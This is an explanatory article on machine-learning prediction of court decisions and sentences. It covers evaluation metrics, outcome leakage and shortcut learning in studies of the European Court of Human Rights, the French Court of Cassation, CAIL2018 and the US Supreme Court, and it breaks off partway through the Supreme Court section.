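# Machine-learning prediction of court decisions and sentences: accuracy, bias and how both are tested

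## What court-prediction models predict and how their scores are read

In legal judgment prediction, researchers train models to output a court's decision, charge or sentence from information about a case. The idea of predicting courts goes back at least to 1897, when the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that by "the law" he meant nothing more than prophecies of what courts will do. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) traces computational work on judges' votes back to the 1940s. The field grew quickly once courts began to put their judgments online. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023. Of these, 78 concern China, whose courts have published millions of cases, and at least 27 concern the European Court of Human Rights.

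### What the models predict

The simplest target is who wins. At the European Court of Human Rights, that means whether the court found a violation of a given article of the European Convention. In *Vichara* (2026), a test on Indian appeals, the two outcomes are appeal granted and appeal dismissed. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, study the UK Employment Tribunal, where one judgment often resolves several claims. Their 13,253 judgments contain 33,158 claims. They therefore predict the outcome of each claim, and they need a third outcome, "other", for results such as an order to submit more evidence. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, treat settlement as a separate outcome. In their sample of American civil cases, 44% ended in a loss for the plaintiff, 34% in a settlement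 and 22% in a win, so a model that offered only wins and losses could not correctly predict about a third of the cases.

A model can predict individual judges' votes or the court's decision. Justices of the US Supreme Court vote to affirm or reverse a lower court's ruling, and a forecaster can predict each vote and then add them up. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) do this in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, with a separate category for recusals and other odd votes. A model's accuracy on votes can differ from its accuracy on cases. If a case ends 5–4 and the model gets only one majority vote wrong, it has eight of nine votes right but the case wrong. In a unanimous case, it could get four votes wrong and still predict the outcome correctly.

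In criminal cases the targets are usually the article of law that applies, the charge and the prison term. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports separate scores for each. Choi and Oh (2026), in *Governing adjudication with AI*, divide Korean criminal procedure into guilt, applicable provision and sentence, and argue that the choice of prediction targets itself has legal consequences. A dataset made up only of convictions contains no acquittals, so a model trained on it treats every defendant as guilty.

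People often confuse court-prediction models with American risk tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. Court-prediction models predict a judge's final decision, whereas risk tools predict what a person will do later. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, list the usual targets of risk tools as rearrest, failure to appear in court and new conviction. Bex and Prakken (2020), in *The legal prediction industry*, call such tools "algorithmic experts" because they estimate a fact that a judge would otherwise have to estimate or ask an expert about.

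### From past cases to a tested model

Researchers collect past cases and record two things for each: inputs, such as the text of the complaint, the area of law or the judge's name, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to reproduce. They set some cases aside as a test set and use the rest as a training set. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the training labels as closely as possible. The researchers then run the finished model on the test cases, with the labels hidden, and count how often its outputs match what the courts did.

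The study by Lera and colleagues is a good example because it explains every step. They sampled 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and orders. A large language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text that answers written prompts) answered a fixed list of questions about each document, covering the parties, the relief sought, pending motions and so on, and wrote a short summary. From this output the researchers built 98 numerical inputs per document, including how often plaintiffs had won in the most similar earlier cases. They labelled each case by its final disposition. They then fitted a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. For each document, the trees together give probabilities of a win, a loss and a settlement, and the most probable outcome is the prediction. A case with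 ten documents therefore gets ten successive forecasts.

Two of their choices matter a great deal for how far to trust the scores. The first was to leave out the filing that records the disposition and everything dated on or after it. Including that material would have put the outcome in the inputs, a fault called leakage that Medvedeva and McBride found in most of the field. The second was to split the cases chronologically, using the earliest 80% for training and the latest 20% for testing.

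A random split makes the test easier for a model and inflates its score. Stiglitz explains that Supreme Court cases from one term share a political climate and a mood among the justices, and a random split lets the model train on some 2024 cases before it is tested on others. Bex and Prakken describe a model for the European Court of Human Rights that was right in 75% of cases under an ordinary test, but in only 58% to 68% when all its training cases came from before the case to predict. Courts' views and the mix of cases both change over time.

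Labels also take work to produce, since the result has to be extracted from a long judgment. Watson and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek, to extract 32,030 of their labels, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims from the full judgments. This is sensible because DeepSeek's mistakes can make the model worse but can't inflate its score.

### Hand-coded variables, text and prompts

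The oldest approach still in use relies on variables that people code by hand. Katz and colleagues took theirs from the Supreme Court Database, in which experts have recorded up to 240 facts about each case, such as the issue, the parties and the court it came from. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and retrained it at the start of every term on all earlier terms. The data are clean, but few courts have comparable data, and most of the variables have nothing to do with who has the better legal argument. Bex and Prakken parody the kind of explanation such a model could support: the court will affirm, because that is what it usually does in economics cases under this chief justice. Other researchers coded the legal merits of American trade-secret cases, using factors such as whether anyone had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and predicted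 82% to 88% of cases correctly. But someone with legal training has to code every case this way, which involves doing a good part of the judge's work.

Text classifiers work from the text itself, without coded variables. The simplest kind counts the words or short phrases in a document and fits a weight to each. Watson and colleagues used 5,000 three-word phrases. An advantage is that anyone can look up which phrases push the prediction towards a win. A more elaborate kind converts a passage into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Stiglitz went further and fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a large language model with 70 billion parameters, by continuing its training on material from briefs, lower-court decisions and oral arguments, with the justices' votes as labels.

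Researchers can use a large language model to predict outcomes without fitting it to court cases, by describing a case in a prompt and asking for the outcome. Watson and colleagues gave DeepSeek a description of the claim and a summary of the facts, and told it to return "win", "lose" or "other". One version of the prompt contained no solved examples and another contained five. Leakage is harder to rule out with this method, because the model's training text may include the outcomes of old cases. Published tests also lag behind the technology. The four language models in *Vichara* are small ones from 2023 and 2024 (the best was GPT-4o mini), so their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform.

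### Accuracy and the baseline

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label, so a model that gets 74 of 100 votes right has an accuracy of 74%. This number means very little on its own, as the Supreme Court's October 2024 term shows.

Stiglitz used that term as a test set. It contains 501 votes, 328 to reverse the lower court and 173 to affirm. Reversals are more common because the court chooses its own cases and mostly leaves alone the rulings it agrees with. A rule that always answers "reverse" would therefore be right 65% of the time without using any information about the cases. The score of such a trivial rule is the baseline against which a model is judged. Stiglitz's model reached 74%, nine points above the baseline. Comparing it with a coin toss would overstate the improvement as 24 points.

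Some models don't beat the baseline. Bex and Prakken point out that the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 76% of cases on average, so a rule that always answers "violation" would beat the trained model they discuss, which scored 75%. They note that the model had still learned something, since it recognised some of the cases without a violation, which the rule never can.

Which trivial rule to use isn't always obvious. Katz and colleagues counted 113,454 votes to affirm and 93,161 to reverse from 1816 to 2015. Lawyers' common wisdom is to bet on reversal, which would have been a bad rule for most of the court's history. Katz and colleagues chose a rule that predicts the most common outcome of the previous ten terms, which gets 66.2% of votes right.

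### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of actual instances of that outcome that it finds. In tests by Lera and colleagues, predictions of a plaintiff win had a precision of 77% and a recall of 40%. For every 100 documents from cases that plaintiffs won, the model correctly identified 40 and wrongly labelled about 12 other documents as plaintiff wins. Predictions of settlement had higher recall (84%) but lower precision (57%).

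The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. For the plaintiff wins, it is about 0.53. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

This is where the always-reverse rule falls apart:

- For "reverse", its precision is 328 out of 501, or 0.65, and its recall is a perfect 1, which gives an F1 of 0.79.
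- For "affirm", it never finds a single vote, and its F1 is 0.
- The macro F1 is the average of 0.79 and 0, or 0.40.

Stiglitz's model has a macro F1 of 0.72, so the gap to the trivial rule is much wider on this measure than on accuracy. The model is weaker on votes to affirm. It misses about four in ten of them, and 37% of its predictions to affirm are wrong.

Papers sometimes report an average that weights each outcome by how common it is. This weighting raises the always-reverse rule's score to 0.52, so it helps to check which average a table reports.

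### Probabilities and calibration

Most models first produce a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off that turns it into a predicted outcome. Accuracy, precision and recall all change with the cut-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that in real use this choice depends on values, because it determines which kind of error will be more common.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a given outcome gets a higher predicted probability of that outcome than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two plaintiffs who won had predicted chances of winning of 0.8 and 0.4, and two who lost had 0.5 and 0.1. The winner has the higher number in three of the four possible winner-loser pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Lera and colleagues report AUCs of 0.74 for settlement and 0.81 for plaintiff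 wins.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so a model could rank every case correctly and still give probabilities that are far too high. That matters a lot to a client deciding whether to settle. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the votes given a 70% chance of reversal are reversals.

Two scores compare predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of a vote to reverse and the outcome, counted as 1 for a vote to reverse and 0 for a vote to affirm. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the justice votes to reverse and 0.49 if not. For the expected calibration error, researchers sort the forecasts into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and measure the gap in each bin between the average forecast and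 the actual frequency of votes to reverse. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. If one bin has 100 votes and a gap of 0.10, and another has 300 votes and a gap of 0.02, the error is 0.04.

The table applies these scores to the 501 votes. The middle row shows a forecaster who gives every vote a 65.5% chance of reversal, and its figures can be calculated from the vote counts.

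| Forecast | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certain to reverse", every vote | 65% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "65.5% likely to reverse", every vote | 65% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.058 |

The forecaster in the middle row is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one vote from another, so a low calibration error is useful only alongside a good score on one of the other measures. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish votes, but how good a score looks depends on the baseline. Stiglitz compares the model's 0.17 with the always-reverse rule's 0.35 and notes that the error is about half. I think the fairer comparison is with the middle-row forecaster's 0.23.

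That forecaster needed to know the term's reversal rate in advance, but using the 57% rate that Katz and colleagues give for the 35 terms before their study still produces a score of 0.23.

Sentence length needs a separate measure because accuracy would count a prediction of 35 months for a 36-month sentence as wrong. The mean absolute error is the average gap in months between predicted and actual sentences. Predictions of 12, 30 and 60 months against actual sentences of 18, 24 and 36 are off by 6, 6 and 24, so the error is 12 months. A single large error can account for most of the average, and a one-year gap is much larger relative to a one-year term than to a twenty-year term. Some researchers therefore compare the logarithms of the sentences, as in the log-distance score of *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, so that a given gap counts for more when the sentence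 is short.

### A correct prediction and a correct decision

Each of these scores compares a model's output with a label recording what a court did. Courts make mistakes, and a model that reproduces one is scored as correct. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, distinguish correctly predicting a decision from predicting a correct one.

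A program that looks for skin cancer in photographs of birthmarks does the same job as a doctor, and examining the tissue under a microscope can show which of them was right. A court-prediction model is more like a program that predicts the doctor's diagnosis, because it predicts what the judge will decide. It therefore makes no sense to claim that the model outperforms the judge, and there is no equivalent test of whether a decision was legally correct.

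Bex and Prakken accept, as a rough presumption, that if most judges would decide a case in a certain way, that is at least some evidence that the decision is right. But if every judge followed the model, its accuracy would rise to 100% whether or not any decision had improved.

Reoffending scores are easier to check, since whether a released person was rearrested is a matter of record. But nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), the method for filling in these unknown outcomes affected the results at least as much as the choice of model did.

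Recorded court outcomes are also uncertain labels, because a case that settled might have gone either way at trial, and a judgment that nobody appealed might not have survived an appeal. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, tested how much this matters at the European Court of Human Rights, where a seven-judge Chamber hears most cases and a 17-judge Grand Chamber has the last word in a few. They trained models to predict Grand Chamber rulings and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Models trained in the usual way, with Chamber rulings treated as correct, scored about −5, while models trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored about 19. When tested on Chamber cases instead, the first group scored 14 and the second scored 0. The exact figures are unreliable because the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases and results varied widely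 between training runs, and all the models performed poorly. Still, the models learned to predict different things depending on which chamber's decisions supplied the labels.

Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, argues that a model's test score does not by itself give the probability that its prediction in a particular case is right. If a model predicts that a plaintiff will win, and 85% of its test predictions were right, it does not follow that this plaintiff has an 85% chance of winning. If 98% of Italians eat pasta every week and Claudia is Italian, 98% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that she does, but not once we learn that she is allergic to pasta. A judge always knows more about a case than the model's prediction, and it would be irrational to ignore that knowledge.

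To judge an individual case, a reader can use the probability the model gives for that case instead of the model's overall score. Bex and Prakken object that such probabilities can be badly off. That is a fair worry about unchecked models, but researchers can measure calibration, meaning how well the probabilities match actual outcomes. When the model of Lera and colleagues gave a plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, the forecast was right for 97% of documents. Good calibration doesn't solve the Claudia problem, because it holds for groups of cases, and someone who knows a decisive fact that the model lacks should still depart from its probability.

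How much this matters depends on who uses the forecasts. An insurer with thousands of lawsuits needs forecasts that are right on average, and Bex and Prakken agree that a company that is often in court gains from a model that predicts only slightly better than its own staff. A judge must decide a single case and give legal reasons for the result, and what other judges would probably have done is not a legal reason.

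## Tests on the text of judgments already given

Most tests of court-prediction models use published judgments. Researchers train the model on some judgments, then give it only the section headed "the facts" from others and score its answer against the result at the end of the same document. A high score does not necessarily show that the model can predict decisions, because the court already knew the result when it wrote the facts section.

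Outcome classification means matching the text of a finished judgment to the result it contains. Machine-learning researchers usually call this prediction, their word for any output on an unseen example, but lawyers use that word for something that hasn't happened yet. Medvedeva and McBride point out that a lawyer can learn the outcome of a decided case by reading the judgment. They favour three terms that Medvedeva proposed with other colleagues. Outcome identification means finding a verdict stated in the text, outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting judgments by outcome using the rest of their text, and outcome forecasting means predicting the outcome only from what existed before the decision.

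### The Strasbourg study of 2016

The best-known early example is *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), by Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues. They used 584 judgments: 250 under Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 under Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 under Article 8 (private and family life). They removed the section of each judgment that announces the result. Their program counted the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases, grouped phrases that tend to occur in the same cases into topics, and learned how strongly each phrase and topic indicated a violation. They trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test.

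The best combination of inputs was right in 79% of cases on average, and in 84% under Article 6. Half the cases in the sample were violations, so guessing would have scored 50%. The court finds violations far more often than not, so the 79% doesn't carry over to its caseload. Judgments also don't represent the applications that people send in. In 2015 the court gave 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications without one. It doesn't report those rejected applications, so a test on published text can't cover them.

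The model was 76% accurate when it used only the part of the judgment that describes the circumstances of the case, and 62% accurate when it used only the part on the law. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and only secondarily to legal rules. I don't think the comparison supports that reading, because 360 of the 584 judgments had no law section.

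The court itself writes the account of the facts in a judgment, and Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that this account might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They gave two reasons to think the problem was small. The Strasbourg court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already found, and the parties usually argue about the legal significance of those facts, not the facts themselves. They used judgments, which they called a crude proxy, only because they couldn't get the applications. They therefore claimed that the method should work on applications if judgments resemble them closely enough.

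Later researchers mostly kept the design and changed the model or the sample. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) lists their results. In 2019, Visentin and colleagues reanalysed the same 584 cases and got between 74% and 86%, depending on the article. In the same year, Chalkidis and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.82 on about 11,000 cases. Two studies from 2024, with newer samples, reported 0.69 and 0.71. Medvedeva and McBride also cite a 2022 paper with 98% accuracy. Scores this far apart for a single court show that the choice of cases and text matters a great deal, so none of them can be taken as a measure of how predictable the Strasbourg court is.

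### The French study and its 99%

The most striking score is for rulings of the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, which either rejects an appeal or quashes the lower court's decision. In *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases*, Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 126,865 of the court's rulings and identified which of six types a ruling was with 96.9% accuracy. Their follow-up, *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* (2017), combined several classifiers and reached 98.6%, which other researchers round to 99%. Always predicting "rejected" would score 54%.

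The researchers knew that the rulings stated the outcome, so they tried to remove it. They deleted the words for each outcome, such as *cassation*, and then its verb forms when they noticed that these were still among the strongest clues. In the first paper they also checked which phrases the classifier relied on after the deletions, hoping to find the facts a lawyer would use. They found fragments such as *le pourvoi* ("the appeal") and concluded that the strongest phrases were formulas typical of a particular kind of ruling.

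Zambrano attributes the formulas to the court's strict drafting conventions, which differ with the outcome. When the court rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the appellant's argument with *alors selon le moyen que* ("whereas, according to the ground of appeal"), and when it quashes the decision it writes *alors que* ("whereas"). Deleting the word *cassation* does not remove this clue to the outcome. Zambrano's explanation fits the phrases listed by Şulea and colleagues much better than their own does. They suggested that the scores were high because French judges have less freedom of interpretation and are therefore easier to predict, which may be true.

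### CAIL2018 and LexGLUE

A benchmark is a shared dataset that lets teams compare their models' scores. The largest for court decisions is CAIL2018, with about 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases. Models predict the article of law, the charge and the prison term from a description of the facts. LexGLUE, released in 2022, is a collection of English-language legal tasks, two of which use facts from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

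CAIL2018 is still heavily used. Zambrano's list includes a 2025 study that predicted 96% of charges correctly on 82,000 of its cases. The dataset also appears in November 2026 in work by Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) on LegalEvolver, a language model that searches statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines before it answers. They trained it to write better search queries. If a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it, a search for "elements of the crime of fraud" is of little help. The choice between theft and fraud here depends on whether the owner meant to hand the phone over for good, so a useful query has to include that point.

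The table gives results on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases.

| Model | Law article: accuracy | Law article: macro F1 | Charge: accuracy | Charge: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (the model underlying LegalEvolver), no search | 60.9% | 0.43 | 56.9% | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Max (a larger general model), no search | 78.8% | 0.65 | 76.4% | 0.68 |
| BERT (an older, small model trained on labelled cases) | 80.6% | 0.68 | 76.4% | 0.69 |
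| LegalEvolver | 82.1% | 0.71 | 79.4% | 0.72 |

Prison terms were much harder to predict, and LegalEvolver got only 22% right. Its 79% on charges is not directly comparable with the 96% of 2025, because Yang and colleagues sampled cases evenly across charges, so rare offences count as much as common ones. In the usual samples, a few common offences dominate and push accuracy up. One model from 2018, also in Zambrano's list, had 95% accuracy on charges in another collection of Chinese judgments but an F1 score of only 0.49.

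LegalEvolver scored more than 20 points higher than its underlying model, but only 1.5 points higher than BERT on law articles and 3 points higher on charges. With 1,000 cases, the 1.5-point gap could well be due to chance. Years of new methods have improved little on what a simple classifier can predict from these fact descriptions.

Medvedeva and McBride object to benchmarks that take their facts from judgments, such as CAIL2018, LexGLUE and ILDC, a benchmark of Indian cases. They know of no research showing that a better score on such data leads to better forecasts. They also worry that researchers, lawyers and policymakers may take scores on a popular benchmark as evidence of how well a model would do on undecided cases.

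### How the answer gets into the input

**The court chooses and words the facts.** In lower courts the parties often dispute what happened. The judge settles the dispute, then describes the facts that matter under the legal rules he or she has chosen to apply. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Chinese restaurant that had rented its premises. The tenant submitted evidence that it had left on 31 May, and the landlord submitted evidence that it was still there in July. The judge found that the tenant hadn't left before 7 July and ordered it to pay rent for June. A model that reads the judge's description of the facts is given this finding, whereas a lawyer predicting the outcome before the ruling would have had only the conflicting evidence about the date.

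Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of input affects predictions. They collected 657 Chinese civil cases of ten kinds and asked six language models whether the court had granted each of the plaintiff's claims in full, in part or not at all. Always answering "in full" would be right 39% of the time. They tried three inputs: the parties' evidence, the judge's account of the facts, and the evidence together with the model's own attempt to work out the facts from it, which they call legal fact prediction.

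GPT-4o scored 50.7% from the evidence, 51.5% with its own predicted facts and 55.8% from the judge's facts. Liu and colleagues report that predicted facts closed 38.5% of the gap between scores from the evidence and scores from the judge's facts, averaged over the four general-purpose models. That gap was only 3.7 points, so the gain was 1.4 points. The two models specialised in law did worse when they predicted the facts first. GPT-4o also did slightly worse this way when both sides had submitted evidence and there was a real conflict to resolve.

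The models' predictions also changed with things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the evidence. In cases with evidence from both sides, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a loss for the plaintiff in 2% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last in the prompt, and in 18% when the defendant's did. Plaintiffs actually lost 17% of these cases.

These models are from 2024, and stronger ones may handle conflicting evidence better. Another weakness is that Liu and colleagues had to extract the evidence lists from the judgments. A judge's summary of the evidence may hint at the result, which would make the evidence-only scores too high, or leave out details that a lawyer would have, which would make them too low. Liu and colleagues also only prompted their models. The judge's facts may help more when models are trained on thousands of labelled judgments, since these models can learn which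 of a court's phrasings go with which result.

In Watson and colleagues' UK Employment Tribunal data, a language model wrote the fact summaries from the judgments, under instructions to leave out the outcome. Annotators still found language that gave the outcome away in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. Nearly all the trained classifiers did better on those claims than on the rest. The exception was a classifier that used only single words as input, so it couldn't pick up phrases such as "judgment for claimant".

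Using such clues to get the right answer is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that happens to go with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the task. To see how much their best word-counting model depended on shortcuts, Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek mark which of the model's 5,000 three-word phrases revealed the outcome. DeepSeek marked 200, which the researchers then removed at different stages.

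| Training | Testing | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | All phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 0.561 |
| All phrases | Giveaway phrases removed | 0.609 |
| Giveaway phrases removed | Giveaway phrases removed | 0.616 |
| Legal experts given the same claim descriptions and summaries | | about 0.51 |

A model using only 4% of the phrases beat the human experts, who were law PhD students specialising in employment law. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a model has outperformed lawyers on this kind of text. But the model did almost as well when trained without the 200 phrases, and Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments also contain legitimate signals.

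That second conclusion depends on how accurate the list of 200 phrases is. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek's labels matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on only 53%. Other giveaways may therefore remain among the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek passed. It may also have marked harmless phrases, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a common claim (unauthorised deduction from wages) that a worker would know before the hearing. The experiment proves that the shortcuts exist, but it doesn't measure how the model would score on documents written before the hearing.

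**Coded variables can carry the judge's findings.** Replacing the text with a list of facts doesn't remove the problem if the facts come from the judgment. Zambrano used a language model to extract a list of facts from French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. One item was whether each parent was fit to care for the child, which is close to the question the court had to answer. Including it seems to have done little harm. A model trained on rulings by many judges had an F1 score of 0.79, and 0.80 after Zambrano removed all the items on the parents' behaviour, including fitness. The score dropped to 0.61 without the parents' requests and the child's wishes, most of which a lawyer would know in advance. Medvedeva and McBride describe a harder case, a system for Strasbourg fair-trial claims whose users must answer questions that only a judge can settle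 with authority.

**Random splits mix past and future cases.** The Strasbourg model that Bex and Prakken describe did worse once all its training cases were older than the test cases. Neither Aletras and colleagues nor Şulea and colleagues split their cases by date. This is a serious problem for the French data, because the rulings run from the nineteenth century to 2016 and their language changes. Even with all digits removed from the text, the classifiers in the second French paper could still place 87% of rulings in the right period, usually a decade long. A random split lets a model learn the standard phrases of each decade from rulings close in date to its test cases.

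A model that forecasts future rulings cannot train on rulings from the same period, and courts can change their standard wording without warning. In October 2019 the French Court of Cassation dropped its traditional opening *Attendu que* and adopted a more direct style. A model trained on the older wording would then have had to handle the new style, and testing it on a random split of earlier rulings would not show how well it could do so.

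When one judgment decides several claims, the claims share most of their facts, so a model shouldn't train on one and be tested on another. Watson and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the claims from a judgment on the same side of the train-test split.

**The judgment may be in the training data.** Many judgments are public, so a large language model asked about an old case may reproduce the outcome from the judgment itself, or from news reports, commentary or later rulings that mention it. Removing outcome words from the prompt doesn't prevent this. Watson and colleagues raise such recall as a threat to any test that uses a language model as the predictor. They didn't test for it separately, but their results give no sign that it was strong. DeepSeek scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five, well below the word-counting model.

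Specialised legal models can be at even greater risk of having been trained on the judgments used to test them. JuriBERT, a French legal language model, was trained on text that includes Court of Cassation rulings. The safest remedy is to test a model on cases decided after its training data ends. Medvedeva and McBride would go further, collecting documents from pending cases and recording the predictions before the courts rule.

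### Scores on facts that predate the ruling

Medvedeva and McBride checked what information each of the 171 papers in their survey had used. Only 12, about 7%, tested their models on information available before the decision. Another three might have done so, but their data are private, so outsiders cannot check. The 12 papers cover nine courts and report accuracy between 56% and 79%, while many of the others report more than 90%.

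Seven of the 12 used text as input, such as complaints, briefs or lower-court rulings, and only one of them got above 70%. The other five used other kinds of data. Katz and colleagues, for example, reached 70% on the US Supreme Court using coded variables. The 79% came from a study of asylum decisions whose inputs included the weather and news trends.

These numbers alone don't prove that leakage explains the gap, because the 12 papers cover different courts with different baselines, and some courts may be harder to predict. A better test is to keep the court the same and change only the source of the facts, which Medvedeva did with other colleagues in 2021. When the Strasbourg court takes up certain applications, known as "communicated cases", it publishes a summary of the facts based on what the applicant has submitted. This summary appears before the judgment, often long before. They trained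 models on the facts from final judgments and on these earlier summaries. Their best model, a version of BERT adapted to long documents, had an F1 score of 0.92 on the judgment facts and 0.64 on the earlier summaries.

The drop of 0.28 with early summaries is the strongest evidence against reading classification scores as forecasts, and it undermines the assumption that Aletras and colleagues had to make in 2016. Watson and colleagues rightly note that the drop isn't purely a measure of leakage, because the early summaries lack legitimate information that emerges later, such as the government's reply, as well as the text that gives away the outcome. This makes little difference to someone who wants a forecast, because they wouldn't have the later information either.

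Even the scores on communicated cases vary between studies. In 2020 Medvedeva and colleagues reported 75% accuracy, the one text-based result above 70%. The 2021 study, which used a similar but smaller dataset, reported between 65% and 68%, depending on the year of the test cases. Because the datasets differ, it is hard to say which result is closer to the truth, but 75% is probably the optimistic end of the range.

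An applicant whose case is already under way could use one of these forecasts to decide whether to settle. Someone still deciding whether to apply has no summary to feed into the model, because the court writes one only after it has taken up an application, and only in some cases. That person also faces the much larger risk that the court will reject the application before any judgment.

### What outcome classification is good for

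This kind of work is defensible because courts publish far more rulings than anyone can read, and a program that sorts them by result helps people study them. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) make the best case for it in *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation*, which covers 86,464 civil rulings of the Court of Cassation from 2016 to 2025. Each appeal can contain several grounds, meaning separate legal complaints about the lower court's decision, and the court answers them one by one. They matched each ground with its answer, producing 121,536 pairs, and labelled each pair with the result and the legal reason for it.

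The labelling did not need machine learning. The drafting formulas that spoiled the French prediction scores help when the aim is to read off the result, and a fixed list of patterns found an outcome signal in all but 2.3% of the pairs. Two legally trained annotators then classified 400 grounds by hand without seeing the program's labels. After they settled their disagreements, their labels for the legal reason matched the program's on 181 of 200 successful grounds and 183 of 200 rejected ones.

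Nearly 39% of the rulings that quash a decision also reject at least one of the grounds, which a single label per case would hide. The share of rejected grounds that the court dismissed without giving specific reasons rose from 46% in 2016 to 73% in 2024. Lawyers can look up an article of law in the public search tool and see how the court has ruled on grounds that involve it.

The success rates from that tool are not forecasts. Among the court's answers that cite the old Civil Code article on the binding force of contracts, 90% accept the ground, but a lawyer who relies on the article doesn't have a 90% chance. Floro and colleagues take the article from the court's answer, and when the court dismisses a ground without specific reasons, the answer almost always cites the procedural rule that allows it to do so. Grounds that relied on the contract article and failed in this way are therefore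 mostly left out of the count. Across all articles, about 27% of grounds succeed.

Outcome identification also produces the labels that forecasting studies need. For his custody study, Zambrano used Llama 3.3, a large language model, to extract outcomes and compared its results with those of third-year law students. The model was about as good as the students on appeal outcomes, and as good or better on the earlier trial-court outcomes, which are often hard to find in a long procedural history.

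The defence doesn't extend to systems that invite people to enter their own cases. Medvedeva and McBride give the example of ADELE, an academic website where users can type in a claim about Italian or Bulgarian value-added tax and get a prediction. Its developers trained and tested it on text from judgments, and nobody has measured how well it does on what users type.

Medvedeva and McBride accept that a model might still learn something from training on judgments, as long as its developers test it only on information available before the decision. Watson and colleagues would also keep using judgments, after searching them for text that reveals the outcome, because claim forms and responses from the Employment Tribunal are largely closed to researchers.

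## Forecasts of the US Supreme Court

Researchers can test real forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions because the main case documents are public before the court decides. These include the parties' filings, which are not public in the UK Employment Tribunal, the lower-court ruling under review, and the transcript of the oral argument, at which the justices question lawyers for both sides. The same nine justices hear nearly every case, and the court publishes how each of them voted. In some federal appeals courts, by contrast, the parties learn who their judges are on the morning of the hearing. Human forecasters also predict Supreme Court cases, so researchers can compare the models with them.

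The court is still hard to forecast because it tends to take disputes with good legal arguments on both sides and can change the law as it decides them. Stiglitz adds that the justices influence one another's votes, that the political climate shifts from year to year, and that the court decides only 50 to 60 argued cases a term, which leaves little data to train on. (A term runs from October to around the following June and is named for the year it starts.) But each justice has a long public record of votes, opinions and questions. The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) notes that lower-court judges often lack such a record. A model's accuracy at this court is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

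### Six variables against 83 lawyers

The best-known early contest took place in the 2002 term. Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, set a simple statistical model against 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. Stiglitz lists the six facts that the model used for each case:

- the appeals court it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner (the party asking the court to overturn the ruling)
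- the type of respondent (the other side)
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim

Each expert forecast only cases in their own field, and both the experts and the model made their forecasts before oral argument.

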